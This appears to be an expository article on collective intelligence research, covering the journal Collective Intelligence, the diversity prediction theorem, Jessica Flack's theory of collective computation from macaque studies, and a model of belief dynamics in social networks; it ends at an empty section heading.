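# Collective intelligence research at the Santa Fe Institute and the journal Collective Intelligence

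## What collective intelligence means, and the journal founded to study it

Collective intelligence is the ability of some groups to act more intelligently than their members would alone. A swarm of honeybees looking for a new home usually chooses a good cavity, although hardly any of the bees have inspected more than a few candidates. Traders in a market arrive at a price that none of them worked out. Scholars have written about such cases since at least the 1700s, but the field has only recently gained its own conferences and journal. Several of its organisers work at or with the Santa Fe Institute (SFI).

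SFI is an independent, nonprofit research institute in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Scientists including the physicist Murray Gell-Mann founded it in 1984 to study complex systems, which have many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from studying each part alone. It has a small resident faculty and a larger group of external professors who hold posts at universities.

### Behaviour, intelligence and computation

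In 2022, two Santa Fe Institute (SFI) professors and three colleagues from elsewhere published the first issues of the journal *Collective Intelligence*. In *Editorial to the Inaugural Issue of Collective Intelligence*, Flack, Ipeirotis and colleagues define the subject, roughly, as "the production of adaptive, wise, or clever structures and behaviors by groups". This definition covers things that groups produce, such as a termite mound or a body of law, as well as their actions. Calling these "adaptive, wise, or clever" is an evaluation, so it requires a standard for a good outcome, set by natural selection or by people. Groups are usually compared with individuals, and SFI says in its notice of the launch that groups often, though not always, make smarter choices than their members would alone.

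Collective behaviour is any pattern that a group makes, such as the line ants form on a foraging trail. It is also collective intelligence if the pattern does the group some good, as when the line follows the shorter of two routes to food. Army ants that lose the scent of the main column sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die. Each ant keeps to the same rules as before and the pattern is just as striking, but it isn't collective intelligence because it doesn't help the colony.

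Collective computation is the process that produces the result. Members gather noisy information and combine it at the group level, in this case by laying scent where they walk and following scent that others have laid. Jessica Flack, who directs SFI's Collective Computation Group, distinguished the three ideas in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). In Flack's account, students of collective behaviour look at the patterns themselves, while students of collective intelligence ask whether the output is adaptive. Flack works at the intersection of computation and intelligence, studying the mechanisms by which groups produce adaptive outcomes.

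### A worked example: averaging guesses

Averaging guesses is about the simplest case in which a group can outdo its members. If a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 80, 100 and 150, their average guess is 110, so the group's error is 10 and its squared error is 100. The individual errors are 20, 0 and 50, and their squares (400, 0 and 2,500) average 966.7. The guesses differ from the group's average by 30, 10 and 40, and the squares of those differences (900, 100 and 1,600) average 866.7, which is the variance of the guesses. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance (966.7 − 866.7 = 100).

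Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan and an external professor at SFI, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, a lecture, gives it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity", where diversity is the variance. With θ for the true value, sᵢ for the guess of person i, c for the average guess and n for the number of people, the formula is

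(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

The three-line proof starts by splitting each person's error, sᵢ − θ, into the distance from the group's average, sᵢ − c, and the group's own error, c − θ. Squaring the sum and averaging it over everyone removes the cross term, because distances from an average add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the group's squared error. Page moves the variance to the other side, so the group's squared error equals the average squared error minus the variance.

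So the theorem is an identity that holds for any numbers, and no experiment could confirm or refute it. Since a variance is never negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. It can easily be larger than the best member's, as in the example, where the person who guessed 100 beat the group. The theorem also doesn't imply that diverse groups are wise, as a few variations on the example show, all with a true value of 100.

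| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 150 | 110 | 966.7 | 866.7 | 100 |
| 80, 100, 250 | 143.3 | 7,633.3 | 5,755.6 | 1,877.8 |
| 140, 150, 160 | 150 | 2,566.7 | 66.7 | 2,500 |
| 95, 105, 130 | 110 | 316.7 | 216.7 | 100 |

In the second row, one person's guess has changed from 150 to 250. Diversity goes up more than sixfold, but the group does far worse because the wild guess adds more to the average error than to the variance. *Parallel axes and wise crowds*, a short essay that derives the same identity from a theorem in mechanics, concludes that more variance is better. That would follow only if the average error stayed the same as the variance grew, and a new guess normally changes both. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that the two terms have unequal roles,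 as part of a much broader attack on Page's mathematical case for diversity. Reducing the average error to zero makes the group exactly right, whereas no amount of variance guarantees that.

The third row shows shared bias. Everyone guesses about 50% too high, so averaging removes less than 3% of the squared error.

In the last row, which shows a case of copying, the original three have heard that the average is 110, and each has moved halfway towards it. Their individual estimates are much better, but the group's estimate has not improved. If the three had simply copied the person who said 150, the group's squared error would have been 2,500, with no variance to subtract. Researchers disagreed over a similar contrast between individual and group improvement in an experiment on the wisdom of crowds by Lorenz and colleagues. Farrell pointed out that when people exchanged information, their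 individual estimates improved and their confidence rose. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that better individual estimates can go together with "collective tunnel vision".

A second formula, from another of Page's lectures, is more use for judging in advance when a crowd will fail. It treats each guess as partly random and gives the group's expected squared error as

B² + (1/n) Var + ((n − 1)/n) Cov

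Here B is the average bias, Var is the average variance of one person's guess, and Cov is the average covariance between two people's guesses, which measures how far their errors rise and fall together. As the group grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero, but the other two do not. For a hundred unbiased people, each with a variance of 900, the expected squared error of their average is 9 if their errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of one half, it is about 455, roughly the same as for two independent people.

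Another objection is that squared error penalises large misses heavily and so favours averaging. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that averaging can hurt under a different penalty. Suppose the true value is 100 and the penalty is the square root of the miss. Two people who guess 100 and 200 incur penalties of 0 and 10, an average of 5, while their joint guess of 150 incurs about 7. It would still be absurd to refuse to hear other people's views for that reason. The post concludes that sharing reasons must differ from averaging opinions, which seems right. The theorem covers the pooling of numbers, and much of what people want from a good committee lies outside it. Flack, Page and the other editors list the relationship between diversity and collective intelligence among their open questions, and remark that the patterns are much more complex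 than people often assume.

### The journal

Work of this sort has had trouble finding a publisher because a paper that is part biology and part economics fits badly in the journals of either discipline. The founders of *Collective Intelligence* gave this difficulty as a reason for starting the journal. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, announced it in 2020 with the journal's two owners, SAGE Publishing and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. Knowledgespeak's *SAGE and the Association for Computing Machinery collaborate with Nesta* reported that submissions would open that autumn, and Complexity Digest's *Collective Intelligence* (2021) listed the journal and its editors the following January.

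The first issues did not appear until 2022. SFI dates the launch to the fall, which is roughly right. Issue 1 was out by 2 October, when Complexity Digest carried the abstract of one of its pieces, and had presumably appeared some time before that. The British Library's catalogue dates a paper in issue 2 to 6 October.

SAGE and the ACM publish the journal online only, with support from Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence Design. It is "gold" open access, so anyone can read the papers for free as soon as they are published. The journal accepts both research papers and reports from practitioners. The plan was to attach short commentaries to both, so that academics would have to explain what their results meant for practice and practitioners would have to explain what theirs meant for research.

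The journal began with four editors-in-chief: Flack, Page, the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis of New York University, and Geoff Mulgan of University College London, who had run Nesta until 2019. Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is its founding editor. His MIT Center for Collective Intelligence had already been running a conference series on the subject since 2012. SFI is involved through its faculty but neither owns nor publishes the journal. Before the launch, SFI described the journal as a venture that two of its professors were helping to start.

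It is less clear who edits the journal now than who edited it at first. The OECD's *Geoff Mulgan*, a 2026 speaker's biography, calls him a "founding joint editor-in-chief", and Salzburg Global's undated *Geoff Mulgan* lists him as editor-in-chief. It is harder to confirm whether Flack, Ipeirotis and Page all still hold the post.

### What it has published

The first issue opened with *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence* (Kahneman, Krakauer and colleagues, 2022), a debate about whether noise, meaning random scatter in judgements or behaviour, holds groups back or helps them discover intelligent solutions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein had written a book about the damage that noise does in courts, hospitals and firms. The other two correspondents were David Krakauer, SFI's president, and David Wolpert. The letters set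 out the pros and cons without settling on one answer. The editors took from them the possibility that noise which harms an individual may benefit the collective. The averaging example gives some idea of how this could happen, since random errors that ruin one person's guess can cancel out across many.

The first volume also contained a survey of machine learning, *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021), which had circulated as a preprint the year before. Ha and Tang observe that the fundamental problems of artificial neural networks become more apparent as the networks grow larger and more widely used. They then review work that borrows from the study of collectives, especially from research on how complex patterns emerge from simple interacting parts. *An effective theory of collective deep learning* (2023), a later theoretical paper, cites their survey.

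In *We the swarm*, published in the second issue, Garnier and Moussaïd (2022) review research on how groups make decisions, from fish schools to human crowds. They trace it to two traditions that have drawn together over the past twenty years or so. Social choice theory is the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision, and swarm intelligence is the study of groups, such as insect colonies, that act without a leader. Their main criticism is that existing models are poorly suited to describing how learning and change in individuals affect a group's decisions over the long run. They expect better data from movement tracking, virtual reality and brain imaging. They also warn that applying the results to real crowds will require monitoring that respects civil liberties, and that governments may have to regulate such interventions.

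By 2025 the journal had turned heavily to artificial intelligence. *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (2025), whose contributors included Niccolo Pescetelli and Georgina Denis, collected the views of experts and practitioners on large problems such as climate change. It describes two roles AI could play in a group, as a participant that contributes directly to the solution and as a tool or mentor that helps people coordinate. Two months later, Riedl and De Cremer (2025) introduced a special issue in *AI for collective intelligence* by claiming that AI can strengthen a group's memory, attention and reasoning, beyond any short-term gain in productivity.

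In his 2025 paper *Everyone, everywhere, all at once*, Page argues that large language models have loosened the limits on how people can design meetings, markets and voting rules. Some of those limits are cognitive, since a person can attend to only so much. Others are limits of space and time, since a room holds only so many people and everyone has to be free at the same time. With AI to take in and relay what everyone says, people in different places can speak at once and still deliberate together. Page reasons that removing constraints enlarges the set of possible designs, and so allows groups to achieve more.

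This argument is logically sound but thin. A larger set of designs contains a best option at least as good as the old one, provided the old designs remain available. Whether institutions will find the better designs or end up with worse ones is an empirical question, and Page's paper includes no experiment to test it. *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025), a Brookings commentary, proposes that AI could connect two groups of specialists who now mostly work apart: those who run meetings of experts and officials, and those who build computer models of whole policy areas. AI would turn discussions into data for the models, and model results into prompts for the next discussion. The commentary presents this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence, and its open questions include whether AI in the room helps people reason together or distracts, biases and intimidates them.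 Other researchers have nonetheless begun to build on Page's article and Riedl and De Cremer's editorial, both of which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites.

### The 2023 symposium

SFI held a public meeting on collective intelligence, a combined symposium and short course, at the La Fonda Hotel in Santa Fe on 20–22 June 2023. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI hosts conference-style event on Collective Intelligence* (2023), it was the institute's first conference-style event, with more than 200 people attending in person and 150 online. The Santa Fe Institute's *Collective Intelligence* (2023) lists the programme committee, which included the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Mirta Galesic, who studies how beliefs change in groups.

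Flack, a co-organiser, explained the meeting's purpose by distinguishing behaviour from intelligence. Physicists and mathematicians have well-developed tools for explaining how patterns form in space and time, while researchers in collective intelligence care more about what the patterns are good for. Flack wanted the meeting to bring these two lines of work closer together. The first day therefore covered attempts to derive a group's performance from its members' behaviour and interactions. The second day covered intelligence in collectives, in which the organisers included economies and large language models such as GPT-4. The third covered intelligent solutions under uncertainty and how groups come to know things. The prize for the best poster went to work on swarming oscillators. Other prizewinners had studied food exchange among honeybees, the information footprint of business firms,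 and people's "sense of should".

### Is there one subject here?

If oscillators, bees, firms and moral feelings all belong to one field, the field's name may not mean much. An ant colony, a brain and a committee are all groups of interacting parts that sometimes do clever things, but so is nearly everything that biologists and social scientists study.

Researchers in the field have made the same complaint. Baltzersen (2022), in *What Is Collective Intelligence?*, finds most definitions vague and inconsistent across disciplines. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) attributes this to separate streams of research that have used the term in qualitatively different ways. One stream uses it for the product of pooling contributions from a large crowd, as in online contests. This sense is easily confused with the wisdom of crowds, which often relies on simple averaging. Anita Woolley, Malone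 and colleagues used the term differently in 2010, when they reported a "collective intelligence factor" in human groups. They meant a general ability that a team carries from task to task, much as a person does, and that a crowd of strangers whose guesses are averaged does not have. Malone's centre at MIT describes collective intelligence as individuals acting together "in ways that seem intelligent", without specifying to whom.

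The editors reply that shared questions unify the field. How does a group combine the information its members hold? Where does it store the result, in individual members, in the network of connections between them, or in the way the group interacts with its surroundings? How robust is the outcome when some members fail? Flack and the other editors argue that such "nuts and bolts" problems recur at every scale, so someone who studies neurons may have a method that someone who studies parliaments needs. They concede that the researchers currently work in somewhat separate clusters.

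*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) offers general principles of collective intelligence. It traces cultural learning, vigilance, navigation and cooperative hunting in animal groups to the same foundations, and says the framework also applies to genes in genomes, cells in tissues and humans in society.

The reply has some force, but asking the same question about different groups may not produce the same answer. Brains and parliaments both store information, for example, but synapses and statute books have little in common. Groups also differ in what counts as success. Natural selection sets the standard for an ant colony, while the members of a committee have to agree on one and often do not. This may be why the editors insist that researchers be clear about a group's objectives before trying to measure its intelligence. Even the diversity prediction theorem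 applies to sensors and neurons as readily as to people only because it is arithmetic, and it covers only cases where the members estimate a quantity and their estimates are averaged. The editors describe common principles as something they hope to discover. A convincing one would be a result worked out for one kind of group that correctly predicted something unexpected about another, and Flack's theory of collective computation is an attempt to find such results.

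## Jessica Flack's theory of collective computation

Flack's theory describes how poorly informed, error-prone group members jointly produce something steady enough for each of them to rely on. She developed it with David Krakauer and other colleagues, mainly from observations of one captive group of monkeys. In the theory, each member gathers noisy information and forms an estimate, for instance of which neighbours could beat it in a fight. Interactions combine these estimates into a quantity that describes the whole group. This quantity changes slowly enough for members to adjust their behaviour to it, and their new behaviour feeds into later estimates.

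### Coarse-graining and slow variables

Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few summary quantities and dropping the fine detail. The temperature of a gas, for example, reflects the average energy of its molecules and predicts what the gas will do far better than the speed of any one molecule would. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Flack (2017) adds that the summary must combine the behaviour of many parts, as an average does, and must be true to those parts, losing detail without bringing in anything from outside.

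Scientists normally coarse-grain the systems they study. Flack argues that living systems also do it for themselves, and calls this endogenous coarse-graining. A monkey that has lost most of its fights with a particular rival can forget the individual fights and remember only that the rival is stronger. This saves memory and gives a better forecast than the latest fight, which luck may have decided. Flack concedes that animals with limited data will often summarise badly, so their coarse-grainings may not be "true" in the physicist's sense.

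A slow variable is a summary quantity that changes slowly compared with the interactions that produce it. A protein outlasts the RNA molecules that encode it, and a cell outlasts its proteins. A quantity that changes slowly is useful for planning, but one that changes too slowly becomes out of date. A fixed ranking of animals by fighting ability would soon be wrong as the animals grew up or grew old.

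### The monkeys at Yerkes

The main evidence comes from a group of 84 pigtailed macaques at the Yerkes primate centre's field station in Lawrenceville, Georgia. Flack (2012) brings the findings together in *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*. She watched the group for about 156 hours between June and October 1998, recording fights and signals. The analyses cover the 48 socially mature animals: four adult males, 25 adult females and 19 subadults.

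Which monkey wins a fight depends partly on lasting factors, such as size, experience and allies, and partly on temporary ones, such as tiredness. Once a monkey has lost to another often enough, it begins to bare its teeth silently at the winner when the two meet peacefully. This amounts to accepting the lower rank in future, whereas the same display during a fight means only that the animal is giving in for now. Pairs that exchange the peaceful signal groom each other more and fight less, and Flack concludes from several earlier analyses that the signal causes these differences.

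The direction of signals is much more stable than the outcome of fights. Among the 761 pairs that fought, the result changed from one fight to the next 292 times in all, or about 0.38 times per pair. Among the 704 pairs that exchanged signals, the direction reversed only twice, or about 0.003 times per pair. The ratio between these rates is roughly 135, though Flack puts it at about 165.

Some of this steadiness comes from the choice of period. Flack used data from four months in which no reversal of signals altered any monkey's power score. The data can therefore show that signals are slower than fights during a calm period, but not how quickly the power structure changes when it does. Flack acknowledges that measuring this would take more data.

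### From signals to power

By an animal's power, Flack means the degree of consensus in the group that it can use force successfully. One monkey's signal gives only that monkey's opinion, so a measure of power has to take account of how many different monkeys signal as well as how often. Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013), in *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, compare several candidates. The simplest just counts the monkeys that signal to an animal. A second multiplies that count by the total number of signals the animal receives. A finer version of the second replaces the number of senders with the Shannon entropy of the signals,

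H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the signals that comes from sender j. Entropy is zero when there is one sender, and for a given number of senders it is highest when all of them signal equally often. Suppose three monkeys each receive 12 signals.

| Signals from each sender | Total × number of senders | Entropy (bits) | Total × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 36 | 1.58 | 19.0 |
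| 10, 1, 1 | 36 | 0.82 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve signals from one timid neighbour are almost no evidence of the group's opinion, and the entropy measure gives them no weight. Multiplying by the number of senders still gives them some weight, and it produces the same score for the first and second rows.

Brush and colleagues checked the scores against behaviour they had not used to calculate them: how often fighting monkeys asked an animal for support, and how much aggression it received and used when it stepped into a fight. Measures of how widely the group agreed predicted this behaviour well and resisted distortion by a few unusual senders. But every measure they tried correlated with the behaviour to some degree, so it is hard to tell which calculation the monkeys perform, if any.

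This matters because the last step of the theory requires the monkeys to have some idea of who is powerful, and they can't use a score that only a scientist can compute. Flack thinks the monkeys roughly track how many signals they receive and from whom, which gives them a fair idea of their own standing. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the monkeys behaving as if they knew their standing. In 2012 Flack and her collaborators were still looking for a rule of thumb simple enough for a macaque to use.

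### The seven elements

At the 2021 workshop described in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Flack listed seven things that a full account of a collective computation should specify. They apply to the macaques roughly as follows.

| Element | What it specifies | In the macaque group |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What the surroundings fix | Underlying fighting abilities, which no monkey observes directly |
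| Input | What the group can respond to | Wins, losses and draws |
| Output | What the members produce together | The distribution of power |
| Task | The problem that the output solves | Predicting what an encounter will cost |
| Circuit | The parts and how they connect | 48 mature monkeys and their network of signals |
| Algorithm | The procedure that turns input into output | Signal after enough losses; judge power by the number and spread of signals |
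| Termination criteria | How the system settles that it has an answer | For a pair, the loser's signal; for the group, nothing obvious |

The last row fits least well. Monkeys still fight after they have exchanged signals, though less often, which allows a pair to reverse its ranking later. The group's current answer is therefore never final. This is probably an advantage for animals whose abilities change, but it makes the process less like an ordinary computer program than the vocabulary suggests.

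### Does the group act on its members?

Downward causation is the disputed idea that properties of a whole can influence the behaviour of its parts. Flack distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, "apparent" downward causation, at least some members of a group adjust their behaviour to their estimates of a group-level quantity. These estimates may be wrong and may differ between members.

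The strong form, "effective" downward causation, is much more demanding. The quantity must predict the group's future and withstand small disturbances. Nearly all members must use estimates of it, and their estimates must largely agree. As the estimates converge, the members' behaviour and the group quantity must carry more information about each other. When these conditions hold, Flack thinks it makes sense to speak of a new level of organisation. She claims that pairs of macaques that have exchanged signals show a simple version of the strong form. She states the conditions for the power structure of the whole group but leaves open how fully the monkeys meet them.

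Critics object that a pattern cannot act on its parts because it has no material existence apart from them. If events in each monkey's brain and muscles already explain what it does, the group's power structure seems to have no causal role. Flack answers that in her account all the causation comes from the parts, because each animal responds to a pattern it perceives. Similarly, a driver who hears on the radio that the motorway is jammed takes another road. The jam consists entirely of cars, and the news reached the driver by ordinary physical means, but a good explanation of the driver's choice would still include the jam.

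This reply makes downward causation easier to defend by claiming less for it. A critic can accept all of it and still say that the causes are signals, memories and muscles, and that "power" is a convenient summary of them. Flack explicitly sets aside whether the idea meets strict definitions of causality. That leaves the empirical question of whether the monkeys would behave differently if the power structure changed while their fighting abilities stayed the same.

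### Removing the police

The closest thing to such a test is an experiment on policing. Some macaques police by stepping into other animals' fights without taking sides. This would be dangerous for most of them, but the most powerful can do it almost unchallenged. At Yerkes, the four most powerful monkeys, three males and a female, did most of the effective policing.

In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) temporarily prevented policers from intervening, following the logic of genetic "knockout" studies, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. According to Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*, the removals were short because longer ones might have set off struggles for dominance. The researchers left the dominant female in place because removing her would have disrupted the whole social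 structure.

No other monkey took over the policing. Conflict and aggression rose, friendly contact fell, and the monkeys reconciled less after fights. Their social networks became more cliquish, and they put less effort into gaining allies. Removing a low-ranking monkey as a control had no effect on the overall network.

The control rules out the possibility that removing any monkey would have upset the group. The possibility that powerful males do other useful things besides policing is harder to rule out, and Flack and colleagues ran separate analyses to check for it. The experiment is good evidence that a few powerful animals hold this group together, but weaker evidence for the theory of how they became powerful, because it removed the animals and not the signals. A direct test would have to change what the group believed about a monkey without changing that monkey's fighting ability.

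### How fights spread

Other studies of the Yerkes monkeys examine how individual decisions combine into fights of different sizes. In *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict*, DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2010) started from a record of 1,096 fights and searched for strategies that could have produced it, whereas game theorists usually assume what the players want and work out their best strategies. DeDeo and his colleagues measured how often monkey B appeared in a fight just after one involving monkey A, then subtracted the frequency expected if the fights had come in random order. They did the same for one monkey's response to a pair and a pair's joint response to one monkey.

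They then simulated each type of strategy in a cautious version, where a monkey joins a fight only if every relevant prompt favours joining, and a bold version, where one prompt is enough. When simulated monkeys responded only to single individuals, fights rarely grew large. When pairs decided jointly, or when monkeys responded boldly to pairs, fights spread to nearly the whole group. Only the cautious response to pairs produced roughly the observed mix of fight sizes. The macaques apparently take account of who fought alongside or against whom, as well as who fought.

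That strategy gives every monkey a separate response to every possible pair, so more than 50,000 numbers have to be estimated from about a thousand fights. DeDeo and colleagues penalised the model for its complexity, and it still outperformed the alternatives. It also outperformed most versions in which they shuffled the responses among the monkeys. However, it fitted the most and least powerful monkeys worst, and the most powerful monkeys do the policing.

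In *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2017) asked how close the group was to a critical point, where small changes in a few members' behaviour produce large changes in the whole. In one of their two models, fights spread if each newly active monkey draws in more than one other on average, and die out if it draws in fewer. They fitted the models to 994 fights and then simulated some monkeys fighting without stopping. The group became most sensitive when three to five monkeys did so, or two or three if the researchers chose the most influential ones.

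The influential monkeys tended to be weak, in the bottom tenth of the power distribution. Daniels and colleagues suggest that other monkeys could therefore steady or unsettle the group by protecting or attacking them. They also propose that moving towards the critical point helps a group reorganise when its surroundings become uncertain. The simulations show that a few animals could tip the group, but not that macaques ever do so for this purpose.

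A study of how long fights last bears on the dispute about wholes and parts. In *Collective memory in primate conflict implied by temporal scaling collapse*, Lee, Daniels and colleagues (2017) found that a fight's duration grows with the number of possible pairs among the fighters, not with the number of fighters. Four monkeys make six pairs and eight make 28, so doubling the fighters makes a fight more than four times as long. A fight that starts with a long clash also tends to continue with long ones. Lee and colleagues call this collective memory, but they allow that it may just be individual monkeys remembering and behaving consistently.

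All these studies use observations of one captive colony over a few months. Anything peculiar to that colony would affect them all, so they support one another less than the same number of independent studies would. Keepers fed the animals and removed some males to imitate emigration in the wild. DeDeo and colleagues expect memory to matter in wild groups too, though with more noise from hunger and other pressures.

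### Selfish members and noisy neurons

In *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* (2018), Brush, Krakauer and Flack used a mathematical model instead of live monkeys. Simulated individuals make uncertain decisions about who is dominant, and the model combines these decisions into a power structure. Brush and colleagues could compare this structure with the individuals' "true" fighting abilities, which no one can do with real animals. They measured the match by mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

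Every animal would rather be dominant than subordinate, and in the model these conflicts of interest could make the power structure more accurate, to the benefit of all. A plausible reason is that an animal reluctant to concede waits for more evidence, so the others learn more from its eventual concession. Changing the penalty for waiting also changed the power structure that emerged. The model does not show how often conflict helps in nature.

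The model resembles those neuroscientists use for decisions in the brain, which is Flack's main example of the same process at another scale. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation*, she describes data from macaques judging whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. Early on, a few neurons already favoured one answer, but predicting the monkey's choice required data from many neurons. Near the moment of decision, their activity converged until any one neuron predicted the choice as well as possible. Flack sees the same two phases in the monkey group, where animals first learn separately who can fight and then pool what they have learned through signals.

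The likeness is interesting, but many processes could be described as gathering information and then combining it. It would be more impressive if the monkey results had predicted something specific about neurons. Flack also compares the monkeys with artificial neural networks, but there the timing differs. In the experiments she cites, the networks fitted their data quickly and then slowly learned to generalise, whereas the monkeys gather information slowly and combine it relatively quickly.

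Flack has applied the approach to broader questions about biological organisation, and her Santa Fe Institute profile summarises two of her ideas. "Hourglass emergence" is the proposal that when a system compresses complicated small-scale activity into a narrow summary, it reduces uncertainty, which can allow a wide range of new functions at the larger scale. The information theory of individuality, which she developed with Krakauer, Nihat Ay and others, defines an individual by how far its past reduces uncertainty about its future, so a colony as well as a cell could count as an individual.

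### Spider monkeys and political opinions

*Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* (Ramos-Fernandez, Smith Aguilar and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to wild spider monkeys in Yucatán, Mexico. These monkeys live in "fission-fusion" groups, which repeatedly split into smaller parties and merge again. The team recorded party membership every 20 minutes on observation days over two years, for 47 known animals. They estimated how each monkey's presence or absence affected whether others stayed, and simulated the parties that would result. Then they compared party sizes with the supply of ripe fruit.

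Party sizes carried some information about the food supply, but less than they could have. In the simulations, monkeys that responded more readily to one another formed parties whose sizes matched the fruit supply better than those of the real parties did. The team suggests that the monkeys may be constrained or still learning, or that the measurements may be too coarse, since the researchers checked the fruit only every two weeks.

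The study only partly tests the theory. It could have found no match with the food supply, but the theory set no minimum for the match, so a poor one could always be explained as slow learning. The simulations that best reproduced the real party sizes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each run started from a real party, and monkeys in those runs mostly ignored weak influences and stayed as they were, so some resemblance to real parties was built in. The study is also not independent of the theory's founders, since Krakauer and Flack are among its authors.

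Researchers outside Flack's group have applied her ideas to politics. In *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics*, Widler, Kamińska and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,500 people who belonged to communities and told one another which option they preferred on various issues. Listeners gave more weight to members of their own community. When nobody changed community, each community settled on its own view and stayed divided from the others. When people moved often, everyone soon agreed. When people moved occasionally, consensus took several times longer, and disagreement returned within communities before it disappeared.

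Widler and colleagues use Flack's criteria for effective downward causation to interpret these runs, and conclude that the majority view draws individuals towards it. But the simulated people hear only one another's preferences, and no rule in the program refers to a majority, so a critic of downward causation could explain every change of mind by those exchanges alone. The study uses the theory to describe consensus but does not test it, because it does not compare the simulation with data on real opinions.

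## How beliefs change in groups

People respond to what they think their friends believe, which may differ from what the friends actually believe. Most mathematical models of opinion leave out this difference. In the simulation by Widler and colleagues, for instance, people tell one another which option they prefer, so nobody has to guess. Psychologists have separately modelled how one person's beliefs fit together, usually leaving out the social network. Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, who have all worked at SFI, combine the two approaches in *Networks of Beliefs*, published online in September 2024 and in print in 2025.

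### Three kinds of mismatch

The theory separates personal beliefs, which are a person's own views, from social beliefs, which are their ideas about what others think. Dissonance is a mismatch between connected beliefs, and the theory describes three kinds. A woman who thinks that vaccines work but are dangerous has personal dissonance, because the two beliefs support opposite decisions. If she thinks that vaccines work and that her friend disagrees, she has social dissonance. If the friend actually agrees with her, she also has external dissonance, though she won't notice it until the friend says or does something that surprises her.

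Each belief has a value between −1 (complete disagreement) and +1 (complete agreement). A coupling is a number for how strongly two beliefs influence each other, positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. To find the potential dissonance, multiply each pair of connected beliefs together and then by their coupling, add up the results and put a minus sign in front:

- personal: H_pers = −Σ ωᵢⱼ bᵢ bⱼ
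- social: H_soc = −Σ ρₖ b sₖ
- external: H_ext = −Σ αₖ sₖ bₖ

Here bᵢ and bⱼ are two of the person's own beliefs, b is the person's belief about the issue under discussion, sₖ is what the person thinks friend k believes about it, and bₖ is what friend k really believes. ω, ρ and α are couplings. The full first formula also has a term for lasting outside influences such as the news media, but most of the simulations set this term to zero.

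Potential dissonance, H, exists whether or not anyone notices it. Felt dissonance is H multiplied by attention, β, and each kind of dissonance has its own β. When a personal belief changes, the relevant felt dissonance is β_pers H_pers + β_soc H_soc. When a social belief (what a person thinks someone else believes) changes, it is β_soc H_soc + β_ext H_ext. A friend's real opinion can therefore change a person's own view only by first changing what the person thinks the friend believes.

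### Attention as inverse temperature

The mathematics comes from the physics of magnets. The atoms in iron behave like tiny magnets that have less energy when they line up with their neighbours. They flip almost at random when the iron is hot and settle into line when it is cold. Physicists often write the formulas with inverse temperature, which is high when the iron is cold. Dalege and colleagues treat beliefs as the atoms, potential dissonance as energy and attention as inverse temperature. In their model, a person's beliefs change at random if they ignore an inconsistency, and nearly always move towards consistency if they attend to it closely.

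The standard rule for a magnet with two states gives the chance of a flip as

P(flip) = 1/(1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the change in felt dissonance that the flip would cause. Suppose a man believes that vaccines are safe (+1). He also trusts scientists (+1), with a coupling of 0.4 between the two beliefs, and he thinks his friend considers vaccines unsafe (−1), with a coupling of 1. If he changed his mind about vaccines, his personal potential dissonance would rise from −0.4 to 0.4, an increase of 0.8. His social potential dissonance would fall from 1 to −1, a decrease of 2.

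| Attention to personal dissonance | Attention to social dissonance | Change in felt dissonance | Chance of flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 − 2 × 2 = −3.6 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The man has the same beliefs and the same friend in every row. He will probably keep his view if he cares mainly about being consistent with himself, but he will almost certainly drop it if he cares mainly about agreeing with his friend.

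Dalege and colleagues adapt this rule to beliefs with seven possible strengths. They score every possible state, including the current one, with the same formula and divide each score by the total. With only two states, this method would give probabilities of 0.41 and 0.66 in the first two rows instead of 0.35 and 0.97, because the current state always scores one half. These probabilities favor the same outcomes, but less strongly.

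Because the formula multiplies beliefs, it gives extreme agreement less dissonance than moderate agreement. Two friends who both hold a view at strength 0.33 agree perfectly, but their product is only about 0.11, while two friends at full strength have a product of 1. As a result, close attention pushes beliefs towards the extremes. Dalege and colleagues defend this by arguing that extreme beliefs are less ambiguous and so probably satisfy the need for consistency better. Still, some of the radicalization in their simulations comes from the choice of formula.

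### Two surveys

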